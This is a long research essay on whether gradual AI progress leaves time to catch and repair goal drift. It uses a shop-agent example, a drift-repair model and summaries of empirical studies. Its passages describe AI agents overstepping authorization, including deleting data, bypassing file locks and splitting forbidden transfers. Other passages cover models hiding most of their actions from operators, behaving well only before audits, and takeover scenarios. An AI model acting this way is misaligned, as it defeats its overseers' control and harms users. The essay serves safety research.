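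On this view, an agent's faults show up while they can still do little damage. An agent that will one day run a marketplace with thousands of sellers first runs a single shop and makes mistakes there. If it tends to interpret its budget loosely, it will probably do so with $500 of postage before $5 million of supplier credit. The developer can correct the habit, check that the correction worked, and then let the agent become a little more capable.

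In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano develops the point by separating two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky conflates. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already build toy models of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might act well in order to deceive its operators. He also sees nothing in foreseeable training methods that would require good behavior to carry over from low to high intelligence in a single jump, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises.

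This is a strong answer to Soares, who expects habits of restraint to fail when capability spreads far beyond training. If training never stops, the agent relearns its restraint at each new level of capability. An agent might hide its abilities and so skip the small failures, but Christiano doubts that this could last, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things and that training would select against an AI that held back. He also expects AI to help fix failures, because he thinks AIs will greatly speed up alignment research by the time they can double the pace of AI research.

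Joe Carlsmith argues in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the repairs may not have to be perfect. He accepts that an AI that optimized the whole future would need exactly the right goals, but argues that an AI that follows instructions only has to reject the harmful options it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. In his framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how highly it rates its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, how much the prospect of failure deters it, and how much it values the power at stake, which he calls its ambition. If its ambition is limited, a developer could tolerate more error in the other factors. Carlsmith still worries about whether an AI's motives will carry over to new conditions the first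 time safety depends on it.

Rohin Shah took a similar view in a 2021 discussion, "Shah and Yudkowsky". He expected AI reasoning to deepen smoothly as its rules of thumb became less shallow. He also thought many safeguards would raise the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal, even without solving alignment, and that there was a fair chance this would be enough for long enough.

Even so, Christiano thinks the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizable world will more likely take years than decades, and that there is a real chance it takes months. A catastrophe could still look like an abrupt coup. And because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, nothing forces them to fix the problems they find.

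The small failures may also be easy to misread. In his 2021 commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky imagined an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. He expected the operators to conclude that they had a good AI. A shop agent that stops using supplier credit the week before each audit would look the same to its auditors as one that had stopped for good.

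### How many tries people get

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that this assumes a sudden leap. She argues that people lack practice only if today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach them anything. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks there will be more than one shot. She notes that AI has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she thinks it has spent plenty of time there.

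Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the number of chances to solve a problem doesn't depend on how unfamiliar it is. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. Harms agrees that practice on weaker AIs is valuable. But an AI that tries to take over the world and fails doesn't give people experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. The lessons from that failure are useful but, he thinks, insufficient.

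Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her statement that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but still thought its argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She doubts that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Bioengineering, for example, may need many slow laboratory experiments however clever the designer is. AIs could therefore outdo human experts for a long time without being able to defeat humanity, and what people did in that time would matter. Collier was disputing the book's certainty. She thinks people *might* be fine because progress is gradual, but she would agree that the risk is unacceptably high.

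The two sides also disagreed about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario. Sable's engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get past its safeguards. Collier saw this as a sudden break, while other commenters saw it as an extension of abilities that earlier models already had. One suggested that earlier versions of Sable probably had the same thought but couldn't carry it out. Collier then asked why, if Sable is just a stronger version of models people have already studied, what they learned wouldn't help contain it. By making the book's story less sudden, each reply in its defense also makes her question harder to dismiss.

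Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Harms in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He pointed out that Sable doesn't rapidly improve itself, and added that having several AIs of similar power would make things worse, because competition leaves less room for error and fewer resources for safety.

For an agent with a limited goal, the number of tries a developer gets depends on how much damage a failure does. If a shop agent with a target of $1 million earns $1.2 million, the developer can correct it and try again the next day. The developer could learn from hundreds of failures like this. If the agent overshoots by taking control of its whole industry, there may be nobody left who can correct it. Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't provide a second try after a failure of that kind. But it does make the last harmless failure more like the first serious one, and the developer's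 chances then depend on how much time separates the two.

### Continuous, slow and free of thresholds

Much of this debate runs together three properties that progress might have:

- Progress is *continuous* if AI passes through every level of ability between a weak system and a strong one.
- It is *slow* if it stays near each level long enough for people, or the agent, to find and repair the faults that appear there.
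- It is *free of thresholds* if a small gain in ability always has a small effect.

Continuous progress can still be very fast, so continuity alone offers little reassurance. According to Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, "continuous" doesn't have its mathematical meaning in this debate, since a continuous function can describe even a very sudden takeoff. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2023), compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point on it is about as high as the points a millimeter away. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

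A feedback loop can produce the same effect. If each advance in AI makes the next one slightly faster, no single step is much larger than the one before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity but could look much like one to people living through it.

Progress can also be slow and still cross a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, there will be about 22 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and an engineer could move from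 one to the other gradually, by adding a little uranium at a time.

Yudkowsky thinks small advances in technology often produce large jumps in effect. The first critical nuclear pile came only an hour after an almost critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. He also suggests that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. His main example is the human brain, which shares nearly all its design with a chimpanzee's but has had vastly more effect on the world.

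In his reply about chimpanzees, Christiano argues that natural selection never aimed at making a useful animal, so usefulness could jump when humans appeared. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so it should rise smoothly. He adds that when nobody is optimizing a feature of a technology, that feature often changes rapidly. Most developers optimize how much an agent can earn, and far fewer optimize how well it keeps to a limit. By Christiano's reasoning, a shop agent's earnings should therefore improve smoothly, while its restraint could change abruptly. The developer could avoid this by training and measuring restraint as carefully as sales.

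Yudkowsky objects that the whole argument for smooth progress rests on ignorance. In his view, it assumes that because something different happened with evolution, smooth progress is the default again. This is a fair complaint about a confident forecast, but his own expectation of a sharp change has little more support than the one case of humans and chimpanzees.

The supplement to the book goes further and holds that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. It says thresholds matter only because they mean people must act early. Speed would be irrelevant if repair never worked, or if everything depended on one attempt at the end. But if repair works at all, speed has to matter, and a simple calculation can show how much.

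### A race between drift and repair

The numbers in this example are invented, and its only purpose is to compare fast growth with slow growth. Let x be how far an agent has drifted from the goal its developer gave it. A period of growth adds 2 units of drift in total, spread evenly over T months. Repair, by the agent or by people, removes drift at a rate of k = 1 per month. If growth stopped, this would clear about 63% of the existing drift in a month. The edge of the basin of restraint is at b = 0.5, and an agent that drifts past it won't come back. While the agent is inside the basin,

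dx/dt = 2/T − kx.

Drift peaks when growth ends, at

(2/kT)(1 − e^(−kT)).

If growth takes 12 months, drift peaks at 0.17, well inside the basin. If it takes four months, drift peaks at 0.49, barely inside. If it takes one month, drift would reach 1.26 even if repair kept working throughout, so the agent passes the edge after about nine days. Growth is smooth in all three cases and adds the same amount of drift.

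This version assumes that an agent close to the edge is as willing to repair itself as one that has hardly drifted. That is generous, because a shop agent that has come to want more than $1 million will start to see some repairs as losses. Suppose instead that willingness fades steadily with drift and reaches zero at the edge:

dx/dt = 2/T − kx(1 − x/b).

Repair is slow when drift is small, because there is little to repair, and when drift is large, because the agent hardly wants to repair it. Repair is fastest halfway to the edge, at x = 0.25, where it removes kb/4 = 0.125 units of drift per month. Growth spread over 12 months adds 2/12 = 0.167 units per month, which is more than repair can remove.

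| Months of growth | Peak drift if willingness is constant | Result if willingness fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 (past the edge) | Leaves the basin after about 8 days |
| 4 | 0.49 | Leaves after about 1.2 months |
| 12 | 0.17 | Leaves after about 7.3 months |
| 16 | 0.13 | Stays inside |

The 12-month case, which looked very safe when willingness was constant, now fails. If growth takes 16 months or more, drift never passes 0.25, and the agent would stay in the basin however long that pace continued. The agent can also survive slightly faster growth if it ends soon enough. When growth takes 15 months, drift outpaces repair but has reached only about 0.30 when growth stops, and the agent then recovers. The shortest safe growth period is about 14.3 months.

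Faster repair has the same effect as slower growth. With 12 months of growth, the agent stays below 0.25 if k is at least 1.33. In both versions, the result depends only on k multiplied by T, which is roughly the number of rounds of repair that fit into the period of growth. The agent needs a product of about 3.9 when willingness is constant and about 14.3 when it fades. A developer who expects growth to take half as long as planned could keep the agent just as safe by making repair twice as fast.

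Continuity therefore helps only if it leaves time for repair and someone uses that time. Collier's claim that fast but continuous progress would still give people several tries holds when k multiplied by T is large. In this example, very fast continuous progress would be little better than a sudden leap.

### When every snapshot looks stable

Climate researchers call this kind of failure *rate-induced tipping*. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin et al., 2012) describes how a system can leave a stable state because conditions change too quickly for it to keep up, even if the stable state never disappears. Similarly, a waiter can carry a full glass slowly across a room but will spill it by running. The paper demonstrates the effect in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance.

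The example with fading willingness has the same mathematical form as a standard case of rate-induced tipping. At any level of capability, an agent that stopped growing while inside the basin would return to its original goal, and it leaves the basin only if its capability grows too fast.

This creates a problem for testing. A developer might copy the shop agent at the end of each month, let the copy work through its backlog of repairs, and then test it. In the 12-month case, the copies from the first seven months would all recover and pass, but the agent itself would leave the basin about eight days after the seventh copy was made.

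Measuring drift directly would give some warning, but the measurements could be misleading. In the 12-month case, drift reaches 0.11 after one month, 0.18 after two, 0.22 after three and 0.27 after four. The monthly increases shrink at first, so the developer might reasonably think that drift is leveling off. It then speeds up again, rising to 0.31, 0.37 and 0.46. During the slow stretch in the middle, repair is already working as fast as it can.

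Pausing growth at the end of the seventh month would still let the agent recover, but drift would take nearly five months to fall to 0.05, because an agent so close to the point of no recovery has little motivation to repair itself. If the developer paused after the third month, this would take about two months. Waiting for clear evidence of a problem therefore means a longer pause, and in this example waiting a week or so too long makes the pause useless.

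### Repair that speeds up

The example holds the rate of repair fixed while capability grows, which may be too pessimistic. Christiano expects AI to accelerate work on alignment along with everything else. A more capable shop agent could also compare its notes with the developer's instructions more often and more thoroughly.

This matters most if growth accelerates. Take the 16-month case, which was safe when growth was even, and suppose the same 2 units of drift arrive on a smooth curve that doubles its pace every four months. If repair stays at k = 1 and willingness fades, the agent leaves the basin after about 14 months, because most of the drift arrives near the end, when repair can no longer keep up. But if repair also doubles its pace every four months, drift never gets above about 0.02, so whether repair speeds up along with drift matters far more than whether the curve is smooth.

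Repair may not keep pace with capability. An agent's ability to repair itself depends on its reflective capacity, which may lag behind its power. People's ability to repair it depends on meetings, audits, regulators and courts, none of which get faster because an AI does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally that rapid change would leave society no time for long deliberation or "slow trial and error." In the shop, software could check every transaction within seconds, but if only the developer can decide whether a new kind of credit breaks the budget, repairs must wait for the developer's answer.

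People may also see a fault and not fix it. Harms thinks developers already notice a steady trickle of warning signs, but that the signs are too mild to make most developers change course. Gradual progress could make this worse, since each sign would be only slightly more alarming than the one before, and ten small failures might prompt fewer repairs than one shocking failure.

### Damage done before the repair

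The example also treats drift as harmless if the agent eventually returns to its goal. In the four-month case with constant willingness, the agent stays inside the basin and recovers completely. But its drift is above 0.4 for about 2.6 months, and it keeps acting during that time. A shop agent with a temporarily loose idea of its budget could sign a five-year lease, borrow $5 million, or start a helper program with no limit on sales. The lease and the debt would remain after the agent's understanding of its budget recovered, and the helper might have its own goal to protect.

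A developer has reason to care about peak drift as well as eventual recovery, because an agent could do something irreversible before it recovers. If willingness is constant, drift peaks at only 0.17 in the 12-month case, so slower growth would help even if the agent would have recovered anyway. The developer could also forbid long commitments, such as leases, while the agent's abilities are changing quickly. An agent with limited ambition should lose little by waiting a few months to make them.

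### A limit that never came under strain

A developer can't start repairing a fault until it appears. If a shop agent's $1 million limit was never tested in training, its earnings may rise smoothly from $40,000 to $999,999 over two years without giving the developer any reason to worry. The fault first appears at $1 million, and slower growth only delays it.

Harms also suggests that AIs too weak to take over the world may never have thoughts or habits that lead toward a takeover, because these wouldn't benefit them. The first AI that could succeed might also be the first to put a lot of effort into scheming. Harms finds this hard to judge, and his view that people get only one shot doesn't depend on it.

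The most troubling threshold of this kind may be the point at which an agent can avoid being caught. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing wrong, because they would notice the remaining 5%. An AI that is certain it can hide everything doesn't have that reason to behave. For the shop's developer, an agent that can hide 95% of its borrowing would appear to keep to its budget perfectly. A slight improvement in its bookkeeping could then change its behavior completely without any change in its goal. The developer could look for this fault earlier by giving the agent a test account, provided the agent really believes that nobody checks it.

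## Experiments on whether AI models keep to limited goals

An agent may not learn to keep to a limit that training never tested. This fault is easy to reproduce in a laboratory, and researchers did so before language models could run anything like a shop. Langosco and colleagues defined it, under the name goal misgeneralization, for agents that learn from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to any system that learns, and required that the system still be capable of the intended task. One agent in the paper gets stuck when someone turns its view upside down, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the agent has lost a skill.

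### Learning to chop before learning to stop

In a small simulated world called Tree Gridworld, an agent earns a reward for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, and very slowly when none are left, so the agent does best if it holds back when trees are scarce. It learns as it goes, in 256 copies of the world, and nobody resets a world it has ruined.

At first the agent moves at random, and about ten trees are usually standing. Then it learns to chop, and its reward rises. Up to this point chopping faster has always earned more reward, so its experience fits "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. It keeps chopping even where only one to three trees remain, and most of the worlds lose all their trees. After a long period of almost no reward, it learns to leave the last few trees alone. By the end it mostly spares the trees when six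 or fewer are left, and six to nine are usually standing. In another version, where trees can't grow back once they are all gone, the agent still cuts them all down and cannot recover.

In this experiment, the agent gained power before it learned restraint, and it recovered only where the damage was reversible. But the agent had no stated limit and couldn't examine its goals. It corrected its behavior because its rewards fell, and an agent running a shop wouldn't necessarily get that signal when it passed its target.

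In another of their worlds, agents collect apples, along with shields that protect them from monsters. Agents trained for only 25 steps at a time rarely saw the world without monsters, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time had seen the world without monsters and switched to apples once the monsters were gone. This supports letting a shop agent reach its ceiling during training.

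### Holding two quantities steady

Few experiments give a language model a target that it can overshoot. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models this way, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down, much as a body regulates its temperature. After each action the model saw its reward, which was lower if the quantity was too high or too low. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each test.

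Both models could usually manage one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often started well and then pushed one of them far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. With a few interruptions, it kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 units at step 99. The quantity was then 10,984 units above its target, although the random changes the model was supposed to offset were only a few units each.

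In a related test, the models had to allocate ten units per step between two goods, with diminishing returns from each. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first good from step 11 to the end. Telling the models to balance the goods helped a lot, but even with that hint, GPT-4o mini spent 95 steps of one trial on a single good.

Ambition is a poor explanation for the overshooting, because overshooting reduced the models' reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may imitate its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or fall back on maximizing when it is confused. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that models that go wrong usually don't recover. If so, these models can return to restrained behavior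 in long tasks only after small deviations. The trials provide little evidence on whether greater capability helps, because both models were small and the researchers didn't intend to compare them.

### When a temporary goal should end

An agent that must stop at $1 million has to notice that it has reached the target and then change what it is doing. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar switch in a simulation where a model manages an investment fund whose overall goal is to minimize carbon emissions. The model must first pursue profit, for instance until the fund's assets pass $5 billion, and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 steps, and the researchers score the ten steps that follow.

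One score measures drift in what the agent buys. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in an undisturbed run and 60% after a profit phase, its drift is 0.2. A second score measures its failure to sell the high-profit stocks it no longer needs. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, but in the hardest version, with 64 steps of profit-seeking and messages urging it to continue, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps and without such messages. All four models tended to do worse at selling than at buying. A shop agent with the same weakness might stop launching products at $1 million but leave its advertising running.

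Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word fragment, so the length of the text mattered little. When they replaced the agents' past actions with nonsense, the agents became worse at resuming the task as the nonsense grew longer. The most likely cause is that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, although many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

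The larger models kept to their goal better here, but not in every test. In another version, the agent had a single goal throughout and received emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted by more than 0.9, while their smaller counterparts drifted by 0.5 to 0.6. An explicit instruction to ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift in every model, and reduced it more in the larger ones.

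The larger models may have been more responsive to what the fund's stakeholders seemed to want. That would be a reasonable way for an assistant to handle a vague instruction, and the drift score can't distinguish it from losing the goal.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) and a more explicit prompt. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

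The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and drift away from profit, and had a stronger model take over with access to the full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and ran the fund for ten more before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

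This is quite close to what happens when a developer upgrades an agent in the middle of a job. The new model is more capable but has the same written instruction and the old agent's record. If the old agent treated supplier credit as free money, the new model may do the same on a larger scale. The comparison with a capability jump isn't exact, because the stronger model also had different training.

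Menon and colleagues also tested some models with and without extended reasoning, which comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. Reasoning generally helped after the first kind of handover. It also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, replacing the profit goal with an emissions goal. The model switched to the new goal with reasoning but kept pursuing the old one without it.

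But the benefit wasn't consistent. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two newer models that weren't resilient to this pressure. Handovers caused less trouble in the emergency room than in the fund, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. Many people would prefer an agent that drifts toward treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score isn't clearly a sign of good values.

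### Limits that conflict with trained values

Some limits are harder for a model to keep because they conflict with what its training taught it to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks and one standing rule. In some runs the rule favored speed or convenience over security, and in others it favored security. The code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule the agent had.

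GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that favored speed over security. As it read more comments about security, it broke the rule more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It almost always obeyed the opposite rule, which favored security over speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without pressure, but it also broke rules when given arguments for security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exposed private data after reading comments that this would be useful.

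These agents resemble the shop agent that decides to keep trading because closing would ruin a small supplier. It makes this exception because of a value that its developer probably wanted it to have. An email claiming that customers' data was at risk might therefore get an agent to exceed its budget more easily than an offer of higher profits would. The experiment used small programs, forced a choice between two options, and covered only three pairs of values. It also didn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same model.

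Ten runs per condition is also a small number. If an agent breaks its rule in none of ten independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With no violations in 240 independent runs, that upper limit would fall to 1.2%.

### The same model with more freedom to act

A coding agent consists of a model and a *framework*, the software that lets the model run commands and may require it to ask permission first. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 500 ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often the agent did something the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting the only copy of a set of passwords. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent took unauthorized actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks for permission, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks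 off. Both frameworks ran the same model, so the gap didn't come from a difference in any restraint the model had learned.

Those results seem to show that more freedom leads to more overstepping, but the results of a follow-up are less clear-cut. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 tasks and found overstepping in 19.5% of them. They attributed 56% of the variation to the framework, 21% to the model and the rest to particular combinations of the two. This time the worst combination, at 57.2%, used OpenHands. The follow-up used a different set of models, added nudges toward overstepping, and deliberately chose more of the tasks on which each agent had overstepped before. Its rates therefore don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, and the safest framework in one test may not be the safest in another.

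Stating the limit usually helps. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had authorized, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request did not. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks. In another test, from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an explicit prohibition stopped two of three models from bypassing a file lock, but the third, Kimi K3, continued to bypass it.

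*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a more basic change, from models that can only answer to models that can carry out actions. When they could act, agents built on two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, sometimes split a forbidden transfer into several permitted ones to give the user what they had asked for, even though nobody had told them to evade the rule.

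An agent can also stay within a limit on effort and still waste all the effort it is allowed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched for information using a source that kept failing. When the researchers raised the limit from 8 actions to 16 and told the agents about it, the agents roughly doubled their searches but succeeded no more often. They treated the limit as an amount to use up. An outside rule that made them stop worked better than letting them decide when to stop.

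### Whether capability helped

The table gives the best available answer from each experiment. "Better" means that the more capable model, or the same model given more capability, kept to its limit or assigned goal more reliably.

| Experiment | What the agent had to do | Comparison | Effect of more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld | Chop no faster than trees regrow | One agent during training | Worse at first, then better |
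| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Hold two quantities at their targets | Two small models | Unknown |
| Arike and colleagues, temporary goal | Return to the main goal on time | Larger and smaller models from two families | Better |
| Arike and colleagues, plain prompt with a profit goal | Keep the goal under pressure | The same four models | Worse |
| Menon and colleagues, pressure | Keep the goal under pressure | Newer models and GPT-4o mini | Better |
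| Menon and colleagues, handover | Undo a weaker agent's drift | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini; reasoning on and off | Mostly better |
| Saebo and colleagues | Follow a rule despite contrary arguments | Three models from different companies | Unknown |
| Qu and colleagues | Do only what the user authorized | Three models in each of four frameworks | No consistent order |
| *SNARE* | Do only what the user authorized | Five models in each of four frameworks | Unknown; framework mattered more |
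| Lim and Neo | Respect file locks, logins and questions | Three models from different companies | No consistent order |
| *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance* | Avoid a forbidden transfer | Models that gain the power to act | Worse |
| *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* | Stop searching when it is useless | Mainly budgets of 8 and 16 actions | Unknown |

More capable language models were mostly better at remembering an assigned goal and returning to it. This is some evidence against the idea that capability by itself weakens limits, but remembering a goal is partly a skill, so it is likely to improve with other skills. Results were less encouraging when the agent gained the means to do something it shouldn't, or had a plausible reason to reinterpret its instructions. These cases are closer to the original worry about capability jumps.

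### Raising capability while the limit stays fixed

Most of these experiments make a task longer or increase the pressure on a model whose abilities stay the same, so they don't test the effect of growing capability. The comparisons between models do vary capability, but they vary other things too. GPT-5.1 is more capable than GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI also trained it differently, perhaps including on how to follow instructions. And in nearly all the language model tests, the limit was a sentence in a prompt, while the argument about capability jumps is largely about limits that training put into the model.

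OpenAI's experiment with stories about well-behaved AIs came closer because it trained a disposition into a model before adding training in reasoning, but it didn't test a limited goal. Researchers could combine that approach with a simulated shop in four steps.

1. *Train the limit.* Take a model with downloadable weights and have it run thousands of short simulated businesses, with ceilings from $500 to $5,000 that it is able to reach. Penalize it for passing the ceiling, overspending, opening a second shop or leaving helpers running. When violations become rare in new simulations, save a copy.
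2. *Raise capability.* Train some copies further in planning, negotiation and programming, using tasks that contain no ceilings. Give another copy better tools and more time to reason, without changing its weights.
3. *Train a control group.* Give other copies the same amount of further training on material that doesn't improve their business skills. Otherwise, any loss of restraint might be an effect of further training in general.
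4. *Offer every copy the same temptation.* Let each one run the shop as well as it can, and also offer each one a ready-made deal worth $50,000 that it only has to accept.

The last step matters because a stronger agent may exceed its ceiling more often simply by being more able to. If the original copy accepts the $50,000 deal as often as the stronger one, the limit was unsound from the start and greater skill only revealed the flaw. If only the stronger copies accept, the added learning probably changed the limit. A similar change in the control group would suggest that forgetting, rather than greater capability, was the cause. The copy with better tools is also useful because its weights haven't changed.

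The same setup could test whether the speed of training affects how well models keep their limits. One group of copies would get all its extra training at once, followed by ten rounds of repair, in which researchers look for violations and retrain the model on its limit. A second group would get the same training in ten installments, with one round of repair after each. Both groups would get the same amount of training and repair, so any difference between them would come from the timing. A third group could get the installments with all its repair at the end, to check whether smaller steps help on their own. The researchers would also have to record violations throughout, not only at the end.

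The experiment would need more runs than most of the experiments in the table. Researchers would need roughly 200 independent runs per group to reliably tell a 2% violation rate from an 8% one. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because one copy might lose its limit by chance. The gain in capability should be large, perhaps enough to raise what the agent can earn in the simulation from $4,000 to $40,000. Some of the stronger copies might keep to the ceiling only because they recognize the simulation, so researchers should make part of the test look like an ordinary business account.

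## Experiments on whether AI models notice and repair changes in their goals

If the limits on an agent's goals weaken, the agent can restore them without outside help only if it detects the change, tries to undo it, and succeeds. Researchers have studied all three steps in language models, but usually one at a time, and they know most about detection.

### Describing a habit nobody named

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave models habits through training that never named those habits, then asked the models to describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on Gemma and Qwen models. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security holes. A third learned to make a conversation partner say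 a particular word, such as "ring", without revealing this aim.

The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The gambling model described itself correctly in every response, the insecure-code model in 82% to 85% of responses, and the word-game model in 56% to 72%.

A shop agent that had learned to overspend might likewise admit it if the developer asked. But these tests show only that a model can describe its present habits. The agent could report that it spends freely without knowing that it used to be careful. It might also give that report without examining itself. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-description by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, so the training may push a model toward "risk" in everything it says, including about itself. The patterns for gambling and insecure code were also unrelated,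 which suggests that an agent could report drift in its budget and still miss drift in how it counts shops.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which also makes a model more harmful on unrelated topics. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Across 15 versions, the measured and self-rated scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

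The models' self-ratings matched their measured harmfulness least well after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71 and then fell only to 0.43 after the repair, while their self-rated harmfulness dropped from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model had mostly recovered, scoring 0.18 for harmfulness, but the two smaller ones had not. A developer who trusted their self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten answers for harmfulness but averaged the self-ratings.

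A drifted model's self-description can also spread the drift. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained an unmodified GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions from a GPT-4.1 that training had made misaligned. The second model became misaligned too, mainly in how it acted as an agent and less in what it said. Self-descriptions from an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. If the shop's developer trained the next agent on the current agent's self-description, the new agent might inherit the drift that the description was supposed to reveal.

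### Planting a thought

Researchers can test detection more directly by changing something inside a model and asking it whether it notices. Each concept a language model processes corresponds roughly to a pattern of numerical activity. Researchers can record the pattern for "bread" and add it while the model is working on something else. They know exactly what they changed, so they can check the model's report against it.

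*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in late 2025) describes this test on nine Claude models. Lindsey told each model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the injected concept, and then name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favorable settings. None of the publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials, though some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests raised many.

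The success rate fell sharply when the question gave no hint about injections. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injected concept and in 20% of trials without one. But only two of the 50 answers from trials with an injection suggested it had noticed the concept. An agent whose goals have drifted would be in a similar position, because nobody would have told it to expect a change.

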